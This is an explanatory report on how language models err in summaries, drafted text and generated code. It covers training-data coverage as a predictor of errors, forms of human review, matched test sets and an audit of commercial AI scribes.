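# Summarisation, Assisted Writing and Code Generation: How Each Fails and What Human Oversight It Needs

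## Three uses of a language model and what counts as an error in each

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Because a request and its answer are both text, one program can condense a report, draft a letter or write software, and organisations now use it for all three. In Gallup's survey of US workers in the second quarter of 2026, 52% used AI in their jobs (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Of those users, 51% used it for writing and editing and 16% for help with coding. Only a minority of workers write code, but many of those who do use AI for it. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, 57% of workers who design software or computer systems used AI for some of that work, compared with 39% of those who read documents as part of their job.

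All three uses produce errors, but the uses differ in what a person has to check the output against and in how much checking makes sense.

### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the step. *The surprising power of next word prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that this process can produce code. After a sentence announcing a Python function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, the most likely continuation is the function itself, so the model writes it.

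The probabilities depend on the text in front of the model, meaning the user's instructions and any documents supplied with them, and on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit patterns in existing text. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real passage, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives a penalty of about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The formula does not take account of whether the text is true, so a false sentence in the training text affects the parameters in the same way as a true one.

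Developers train the model further to follow instructions and make fewer mistakes, but the early asymmetry partly remains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes it to differences in the patterns the model has to learn. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent rules, so those errors disappear as models grow, but a stranger's birthday is arbitrary, and a model can only guess it if the date rarely appeared in its training data (later called thin training data coverage). When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one co-author's dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

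Fluent prose is therefore good evidence only that the model has learned the language, but readers tend to give it more credit than that. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites earlier work by Martindale and Carpuat, who found that users of machine translation reacted strongly to clumsy sentences and much less to smooth ones that had lost part of the meaning. In *ELR-1000* (2025), a dataset of endangered Indian languages, a speaker described cooking star fruit and fish curry, and Google's Gemini, working without added context, returned a readable sentence about bamboo shoot and fish. Nobody who had only the English could have spotted the error. Length also misleads readers. In experiments with two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer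 without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What goes in and what comes out

**A summary** condenses a source, such as a report, a transcript or a patient's chart. The source should support every statement in the summary. In principle, this makes a summary unusually easy to check, because the user already has the complete source. Whether it keeps the right information is harder to check. The Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman point out in *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025) that information essential for one purpose may be useless for another. For example, minutes that record the consensus and the action items may omit a dissent that somebody later needs.

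**An assisted draft** is a finished text that the model writes from a brief or a few notes. It is usually much longer than the input, and the model supplies the added content. For example, someone types that an order is late and asks for an apology, and the model returns four polite paragraphs with a reason for the delay and an assurance about next time. Most of the added text is harmless padding, but any sentence of it may make a claim or promise that the sender never intended. Drafts are common. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, found that 20% of work conversations in its chat and office products produced a document or report, 7% an email draft, and 6% an analysis or summary.

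Summarisation and assisted writing overlap in practice. Harvard D3 reports that in a study of ChatGPT use up to June 2025, about two-thirds of work-related writing messages involved editing, critiquing or summarising existing text. A user who pastes in a letter for polishing has supplied a source, and the polished letter has to match it.

**Generated code** starts from a specification, a description of what the program should do, often together with the software it must fit into. Code has a great advantage over prose because it can be run. Its weakness is that the specification can be ambiguous. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both run without errors.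 *BeSpec* (2026) calls what the user wrote the written intent and what the user meant the true intent. Tests compare a program with the specification on a finite set of inputs, and a mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs. Neither can show that the specification was what the user wanted, which Lahiri says only the user can settle.

How much the request leaves open also varies within each use. When Anthropic rated conversations by how much the model had to decide for itself, translations and calculations rated lowest, and apps and websites were among the highest. A high rating is a warning to the reviewer, because it means the model decided much of the output without instructions.

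### Five terms for errors

*Faithfulness* means that an output agrees with its source. *Factuality* means that it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. An output can have either one without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a source dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the source.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found the same thing in real output. One system, summarising a news article about a London mayoral election, added the year 2016, which was correct but not in the article. The same sentence also named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. The researchers were willing to accept true additions, but acknowledged that their field had no consensus on this. Their results are a reason for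 caution, since more than 90% of the material added from outside the source was wrong in the summarisers they tested, all long superseded. A correct addition is probably acceptable in a sports report, but minutes or a medical note should not contain one. The review standard, the instruction that tells a reviewer what to count as an error, therefore has to specify beforehand whether correct additions are allowed.

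The other three terms describe errors in a particular piece of content. *Fabrication*, often called hallucination, is content with no basis in the source or in fact. *Omission* is the absence of something the output should contain. *Distortion* is content that has a basis in the source or in fact but alters it.

Every summary leaves things out, so a missing item counts as an omission only if it should have been included. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, counted a missing item only if the reference text contained it and safe care required it. Omissions are harder to judge in drafts and code, because the brief may not mention the missing item either.

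Distortion includes changes of certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gives lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding. When Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased the report, it attributed the finding to the disease without qualification. Most of the five models tested raised the expressed certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

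Researchers do not use these words uniformly, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges. For example, one summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe", which *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* classifies as a hallucination. "Distortion" fits better, since the patient did have a narrowed valve.

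Some cases fall between categories. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, and found that two of them wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. The symptoms in these notes were based on what the patient described, but nothing the patient said supported the examination. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a reviewer's instruction that puts such cases in a separate category, "substantive over-reach", for details that go beyond the transcript and change its clinical meaning. Consistent labelling across a team's reviewers matters more than the choice of label.

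Three invented cases illustrate the terms. The summary condenses a surveyor's report on a school. The report misprints the building's date as 1926 instead of 1962. The draft is an email based on a note that promises delivery on Thursday, although the van comes on Friday. The code calculates parking charges from a specification that gives £2 an hour, although the council now charges £2.50.

| | Summary of the survey | Email to the customer | Parking program |
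|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful but factual | Gives the date as 1962 | Promises Friday | Charges £2.50 |
| Faithful but not factual | Repeats 1926 | Promises Thursday | Charges £2 |
| Fabrication | Reports cracks in sound foundations | Offers a £20 refund that nobody approved | Calls a library function that does not exist |
| Omission | Leaves out the asbestos in the boiler room | Leaves out the customer's right to cancel | Leaves out the daily maximum charge |
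| Distortion | "The roof may need replacing" becomes "the roof needs replacing" | Blames the warehouse for the supplier's delay | Charges for a stay of exactly one hour, which should be free |

### Where errors show, and to whom

| Use | What a checker can compare it with | Errors visible on the page | Who is likely to notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The full source | Contradictions and garbled passages; omissions and most distortions stay hidden | Someone who knows the source, such as a person who attended the meeting | At review, if the reviewer opens the source; otherwise after a decision has gone wrong |
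| Assisted draft | The brief, the sender's own knowledge, outside records | Wrong tone, wrong names, promises the sender does not recognise | The sender, or failing that the recipient | Before sending, if the sender reads closely; otherwise when a reply or complaint arrives |
| Code | The specification, tests, the running program | Broken syntax and calls to missing functions, which tools also flag; a missing requirement stays hidden | Automatic tools, then the code reviewer, then users | Within seconds if the code fails to run; months later if only a rare input triggers the fault |

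Omissions are especially hard to catch in all three uses because nothing in the output shows that something is missing. Doshi-Velez and Glassman describe a case worker who reads a summary of a client's history that leaves out a chronically ill relative in the client's care. The case worker then misjudges how much time and money the client has. They argue that irrelevant additions are easier to disregard, but this is true only when the reader recognises them as irrelevant. A reader may not recognise a fabricated dose as an error if it is plausible.

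### What human oversight can mean

The phrase "a human in the loop" covers at least four arrangements, which catch different errors at different prices.

With *review before release*, a person reads each output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Clinicians do this with AI-drafted notes, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often revised names, medication doses and details of tests. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes reviewing quality from holding authority over an action. Its example is a support assistant that drafts replies and creates tickets. If a ticket opens as soon as the model mentions one, the software has in effect made an operational decision. Requiring an operator to confirm the ticket first leaves that decision to a person. Both safeguards depend on the reader's attention, which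 is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes.

*Checks on a sample* take far less work than checks on every output. A team might examine 50 of each week's 1,000 summaries. The team can then estimate how often the system errs and whether the error rate is rising, but any errors in the other 950 remain uncorrected.

In *automatic checks with escalation*, software checks the output first and people see only what it flags, so anything it misses goes out without human review. Tests can block faulty code, a rule can hold back any email that mentions a refund, and an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output, can compare a summary with its source. Doshi-Velez and Glassman observe that spam filters already work partly this way, sending some messages straight to the spam folder and delivering others with a warning so that the user can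 decide.

Last, somebody may have *the power to stop or undo*, which means they can switch the system off or reverse what it did. Software teams usually keep earlier versions and can restore one in minutes, but this does not recover data that a bad version has already corrupted. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed at all. Aalto University therefore reserves full automation for work that is both low-risk and reversible, such as formatting text or summarising logs.

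### Products that combine the uses

Many products chain these uses. A meeting assistant may summarise a discussion and then draft follow-up emails from the summary. Suppose it leaves one engineer's objection out of the summary, then writes in an email to the client that the whole team agreed. The email is false but consistent with the summary, so a reviewer who compares only those two will miss the error. Either the reviewer has to check the email against the transcript, or a person has to approve the summary before any drafting starts.

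An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as file search or a program that runs code, to work through a task in many steps. A coding agent may condense a long bug report, write the fix and then describe it in a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the codebase. That description is a summary of the code, so a reviewer who reads only the description has not checked the code.

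Agents also give people fewer chances to notice errors. In Anthropic's data, the median chat or office conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, and a person could object in each one. The median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had a single human prompt. Anthropic's agents now produce too much for its staff to review in full. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and they have started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

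## How training data coverage predicts where errors fall

Errors cluster in two kinds of material. When the training text covers a subject thinly, a model tends to fill the gap with something plausible. It may also give the usual answer to an unusual case in a well-covered subject, where that answer is wrong. Anyone who can identify such material in their documents can send reviewers there before counting any errors.

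### Why rare facts lead to errors

Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model learns from the training text only that a date comes after the words "was born on". If the text never mentions a person, the model still assigns most of the probability to dates and spreads that probability over the year, so the date it produces will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

"I don't know" would be a better answer than a guessed date, but training discourages it. Passages about birthdays nearly always contain a date, so a model that put its probability on "I don't know" would receive a large penalty on almost every one.

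The OpenAI paper on hallucination, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, turns this into a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, which has learned to predict text and has had no further training. The proof starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into true ones and random false ones. Any language model can do this if we count every statement it gives more than a certain probability as true. The paper proves that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts. If the training text never gave someone's birthday, nothing in it separates the true date from a false one, so the model must make errors on such birthdays both when it sorts and when it writes.

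Nobody can directly count the questions about facts absent from training, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of future sightings will be of species new to the log. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of later birthday questions will be about birthdays the text never gave. A base model should then get at least roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong.

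Facts that appear once in the training text are used only to estimate the error rate. A model may well have memorised them, and its errors fall on facts that were missing from the text. *Innovation* (2026) makes this clear in restating an earlier version of the theorem, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023): the error rate roughly equals the probability of encountering a fact that was not in the training text.

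The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same idea applies to a model's probabilities.

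If 20 million of 100 million birthday statements concern a person who appears once, *s* is 0.20. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.18, meaning at least 18% of answers are wrong. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can come close to this bound, and with these numbers the best one gets no more than about 20.1% of answers wrong. With only 1 million statements and the same *s*, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops to about 8%, which is still true but much less informative.

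The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. This is true of birthdays and case numbers, but not of grammar or arithmetic. Each question must also have many possible wrong answers, because the second term alone makes the bound useless for yes-or-no questions. Finally, the training statements must all be true, and users must ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. These last two conditions rarely hold, and according to the paper, errors should be more common when they don't. For example, an organisation's staff ask about their own suppliers and tenants far more often than the web mentions them.

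### What abstention, retrieval and later training change

The bound does not make errors inevitable in a finished product. According to the OpenAI paper, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Later training can move a model in that direction by rewarding it for declining to answer. The bound then no longer applies, because the model no longer imitates the training text faithfully.

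Developers have had little incentive to make models abstain when unsure. The paper reviewed ten popular tests of language models, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1, while abstaining scores 0.

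With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the model what it finds along with the question. The model can then read the fact from those results, even if its training text never contained it. Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right document and the model reads it correctly and answers faithfully.

### Measurements on rare and specialised facts

The early evidence fits this account. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models were more accurate when the count was higher. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts, and found that accuracy depended less on the count when models used retrieval. *CoLoTa* (2025),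 a later dataset on obscure subjects, credits them with showing a causal link between the count and accuracy as well as a correlation. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built a set of questions graded by the popularity of their subjects and tested whether software could identify for which questions to use retrieval.

Models now recall far more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 expert-level questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower it. In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, but it answered 81% of the rest wrongly instead of abstaining.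 GPT-6 Astra later raised the best score to 44 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience* results page). In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the rest, with 79% correct (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

Those two figures imply that about 12% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to get right. For Google's Gemini 4, that share was only 4%. The measure needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that knows little can also score well on it by abstaining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 8% this way.

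These questions are difficult, but nobody has measured how rare their answers are in training text. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing coverage in *HalluHard*. They asked models about research papers with fewer than 50 citations and artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries, then asked the same questions about papers and artworks they had invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that invented titles don't appear in the training text, while obscure ones appear just enough to prompt a guess. If so, the riskiest material is material that appears only a few times in the training text. Most organisations handle plenty of it, such as information about a supplier with a small website or a regulation that few people have discussed.

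The main part of *HalluHard* tested models on harder, open-ended questions about law, research, medical guidelines and code, and required citations for factual claims except in the coding questions. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, had an average error rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of claims still cited a source that did not support them. Fan and colleagues think frequency partly explains this too, because a paper's title recurs all over the web, while its detailed findings usually appear only in the full text. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found.

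### When the usual answer is wrong

Heavy coverage causes a different failure. McCoy and colleagues' *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) proposed explaining language models' strengths and weaknesses by the problem they are trained to solve, which is predicting the next word. On this view, a model tends to favour a common continuation over a rare one, even when the task calls for the rare one.

Riddles show this effect. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 such riddles to remove the trick, so that the cowboy now leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. Nine out of ten of their errors on the altered riddles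 were clever reinterpretations that the question did not need. People scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the altered riddles were not simply harder.

To check for memorisation, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Where a model could recite a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version.

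None of those models used its reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without it. Average accuracy was 96% on textbook probability exercises and 59% on problems with counterintuitive answers. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%.

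One test problem reverses the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows hides no prize, and switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other. The host opens a door and reveals the other sheep. He was certain to do this if the contestant had picked the wanted sheep, but had only a one in two chance of doing it if the contestant had picked the car. The contestant should therefore stay, but several models recommended switching.

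In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek were asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Both recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive", and six of the models favoured walking in every phrasing of the question. At every distance, "walk" was less likely for the car wash than for a coffee shop, by a roughly constant amount. The need to bring the car thus affected the models' scores, but only as one consideration weighed against the short distance, when it should have decided the answer.

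The same thing happens in professional work. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient histories in which changing a few details changes the correct diagnosis. It reports that leading models diagnosed the typical cases well but often kept the original diagnosis after the details changed. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning ignored the decisive symptom.

Contracts are a less direct example. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models write 8,956 contract clauses. A panel of language models graded the clauses, and humans checked about a tenth of them. About 59% needed legal review or redrafting. One typical clause capped the provider's liability at the fees paid and left out the usual exceptions for fraud and breach of confidentiality. Consumer contracts had the highest share of serious problems, including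 broad disclaimers and assumptions about jurisdiction that may conflict with consumer law. Such clauses look like ordinary commercial wording used in the wrong place, but the study did not trace where the wording came from.

A source can also contradict what the model learned. Recent models handle this better than the riddles would suggest. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film, and then asked the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first given their own answer, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84%. All five models tested were less likely to follow the sentence on better-known subjects. The wording of the request mattered even more. The models almost always relied only on the document when told to, but they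 followed it between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

### What this means for summaries, drafts and code

Of the three tasks, summarisation is the least affected by facts missing from the training data, because the source supplies them. But the source rarely defines its jargon. In an aircraft maintenance log "u/s" means unserviceable, while in a hospital note it usually means ultrasound, and a model trained on far more examples of one meaning may expand the abbreviation wrongly. When a language is scarce in the training data, the same risk extends to the whole document, as in the Gemini translation that turned star fruit into bamboo shoot.

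Models' tendency to give the usual answer affects a summary wherever the source is surprising. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers asked models to write text from supplied data, some of it deliberately false. The data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout changed this to the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to keep every value. Small and medium-sized models added about twice as much unsupported material when the data were false or fictional, while large ones mostly stayed stable. Many real documents contain surprising details, such as an unusual dose or a non-standard notice period, and these are often what a reader most needs. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest two easy precautions, which are telling the model to use only the document and not asking for its view of the subject first.

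Drafting is the task most exposed to gaps in training data, because the brief is short and the model supplies the rest. If the task is a grant application to a small local charity, the training data probably includes thousands of grant applications but almost nothing about that charity. The draft will have the right headings and tone, but it may also include an eligibility rule that belongs to another funder. Invented court citations are the best-known example of this problem, which arises when the model knows the format well but not the specific facts. The remedy is to include those facts in the brief so that the model has a source to follow.

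With code, the obvious gaps in training data are rare programming languages and little-used functions. Recent versions of a library (a package of ready-made code) are a less obvious gap. If a library changed after the model's training ended, the training data covers only the old version, so the model writes code for that version without warning. If the new version has dropped a function, the program fails at once and somebody fixes it, but if only the function's default behaviour has changed, the program still runs and gives different results. Supplying the current documentation and stating the version number in the request both help.

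### How well the explanation holds up

Coverage is hard to verify because developers disclose little about their training data, so researchers infer it from things they can count. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views, and Fan and colleagues used citations. Neither measure shows what was in a model's training data. Rare subjects may also differ in other ways, such as being more technical, so some errors blamed on rarity may come from difficulty.

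Coverage can also be used to explain opposite results after the fact. In the contract study, clauses for government customers were most often ready for use, at 31.9% compared with 19% for consumer contracts. One could say that models have seen many government contracts because governments publish them. If government clauses had done worst, one could have said that they are a specialised type. A coverage explanation therefore deserves confidence only if someone predicted where the errors would fall before seeing them.

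Some errors, such as those in basic spelling, have nothing to do with rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) included a letter-counting task for six models, and accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. GPT-5.4 got one item wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it. The training was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from how the model worked through the question.

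Reasoning is a less reliable fix for missing facts. On the legal questions in *HalluHard*, high reasoning effort reduced GPT-5.2's error rate from 46.4% to 25.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% regardless of effort. If an error disappears when reasoning is turned on, gaps in training data were probably not its only cause.

Models may write Python well because the web contains an enormous amount of it, but training against automatic tests is a serious rival explanation. Developers can have a model write programs, run them against tests and reward the ones that pass, which they cannot do with a letter of condolence. If coverage matters most, a model should struggle in a rare language even when tests are easy to write. If training against tests matters most, the model should do well in any language it was trained on this way, and worse on qualities that tests do not measure, such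 as whether a colleague can follow the code. Good results in Python do not settle the question, because popular languages have both more text and more tests. Coverage and training against tests probably both contribute. The distinction matters when someone deploying a model takes its good results in code as a reason to expect equally good letters or reports.

### Testing for both failures with matched sets

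An organisation can test whether a model makes more errors on unfamiliar cases without knowing what is in the training data. It can take familiar cases from its own work, create a closely matched but unfamiliar version of each, and compare the error rates. *The Riddle Riddle* and *MedEinst* both use this design.

Suppose a housing association uses a model to draft replies to tenants' repair requests. The association repairs most tenants' boilers, but a few tenants own theirs and must arrange repairs themselves.

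1. **Collect familiar cases.** Staff choose 100 real requests of the usual kind, with the tenancy details that the model would normally receive.
2. **Alter one thing.** They copy each request and change the details so that the tenant owns the boiler. Length, tone and layout stay the same.
3. **Write down the correct outcome for all 200 before running anything.** A colleague answers a sample of both kinds. If the colleague also finds the altered ones harder, the pairs need more work.
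4. **Run both sets exactly as in daily use,** with the same model, instructions, reasoning setting and retrieval.
5. **Mark the replies in mixed order,** using one review standard, so that reviewers do not treat the two sets differently.

The results might look like this:

| | Altered case right | Altered case wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar case right** | 76 | 18 | 94 |
| **Familiar case wrong** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
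| **Total** | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The error rate is 6% on familiar requests and 21% on altered ones. In 21 pairs, one reply was right and the other wrong, and in 18 of these the wrong reply was to the altered request. If the alteration made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 670 tries.

The next step is to read the 18 replies that went wrong only after the alteration. Suppose 15 of them promise a landlord's repair, which was the right reply to the original request. The model then gave the old answer to altered versions of 15 of the 94 requests that it handled correctly in their familiar form, or 16%. Chen and colleagues call this share the bias trap rate. The other three errors have some different cause.

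To test for thin coverage, staff could create altered versions of test cases that replace a common boiler with an obscure heating system, then ask the model how to restart it. If errors rise, they can rerun the altered cases with the manufacturer's manual attached. If the error rate then falls back to its original level, the model mostly lacked knowledge, and retrieval may fix the problem. If it stays high, the model may be misreading the manual or still giving advice that suits an ordinary boiler.

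The staff can also use the two error rates to decide which replies are most worth reviewing. If one request in ten comes from a tenant who owns the boiler, 1,000 requests will produce about 54 errors among the 900 usual ones and 21 among the 100 unusual ones. A reviewer who reads only the replies to unusual requests will see 28% of the errors by reading a tenth of the replies. Both rates apply only to the model and instructions tested, so the staff should keep the 200 cases and run them again whenever the model or the instructions change.

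## Measuring the error rate of a deployment

The housing association's matched sets show which requests the model gets wrong, but not how often tenants receive a wrong reply, because unusual requests make up half of the test but far less of the real work. To measure that rate directly, the association has to check a sample of its real work.

### The procedure

1. Draw cases at random from recent work, and run them as in daily use. Cases that somebody happens to remember, or that a supplier picked for a demonstration, will not give the daily rate.
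2. Define what counts as an error, and grade errors by what they could lead to. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, called an error major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrected it. For the housing association, a serious error might be one that leaves a tenant without heating.
3. Write the review standard before anyone reads an output. Besides the question of correct additions, it should settle whether reviewers accept reasonable inferences, whether a fact in the wrong place counts as missing, and what to do when in doubt.
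4. Choose the unit of counting, such as a whole reply, a sentence or a single fact.
5. Give each output to two people who do not know who or what wrote it, and have a third settle their disagreements. Mixing in replies written by staff also shows whether the model does any worse than the people it assists.
6. Report the error rate with an interval, together with the date, the model, the instructions and the review standard.

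The measured error rate can depend more on the review standard and the unit of measurement than on the choice of product. The best evidence is the August 2026 census of AI scribes, *One note in three*.

### A census of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes, because one product wrote two notes per consultation. No real patients took part. The consultations included 57 recordings of UK doctors with actors and 45 simulated US appointments. The researchers wrote the other 40. In 30 of these, they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong.

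Errors were counted in two stages. First, Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and discarded those it rated unimportant, leaving 5,898. Second, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately checked each remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618 candidates, about one in ten of the 5,898.

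The 618 surviving findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several searches sometimes found the same error, so there were perhaps 265 distinct errors. Duplicate findings don't affect the count of notes.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A further 93 findings were invented names or sexes; one note called a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In 53 findings, all from one product, the note left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated aloud. Another 44 findings were invented calendar dates, and in 42 the note recorded a physical examination that never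 took place. In another 46, the note recorded a plan or an option as something already done, such as an ECG that nobody had yet booked.

People checked only a small part of this. A physician on the research team judged 21 surviving findings mixed with nine rejected candidates, with the labels removed, and upheld 20 of the 21. An independent clinician upheld all 12 surviving findings in a different sample. But they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates they saw. They turned down only one of the 46 items, so either nearly everything they saw was a real error or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags. If they were right about the rejected candidates, the strict instruction led to real errors being rejected.

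The count also misses errors because it relies on models. It could include only errors that at least one of the twelve searches flagged, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 discarded at the start. Language models are much worse at noticing omissions than false additions.

The figure is probably higher because the scribes had only the consultation to work from, while a product connected to a clinic's records would often already have the patient's name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations, since it was 43.4% on the UK recordings and 28.3% on the US ones. The census included no notes written by doctors, so it doesn't show whether scribes do worse than doctors. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially, but they used none of their products here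 and released their prompts and findings.

### How the review standard changes the count

The researchers then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review the candidates again under a lenient instruction. Claude now had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

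| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding ties, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A supplier could thus report errors in 28% of its notes while a customer finds errors in 97% of the same notes. Changing the reviewing model also affected the count, but much less than changing the instruction did. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 barely changed it.

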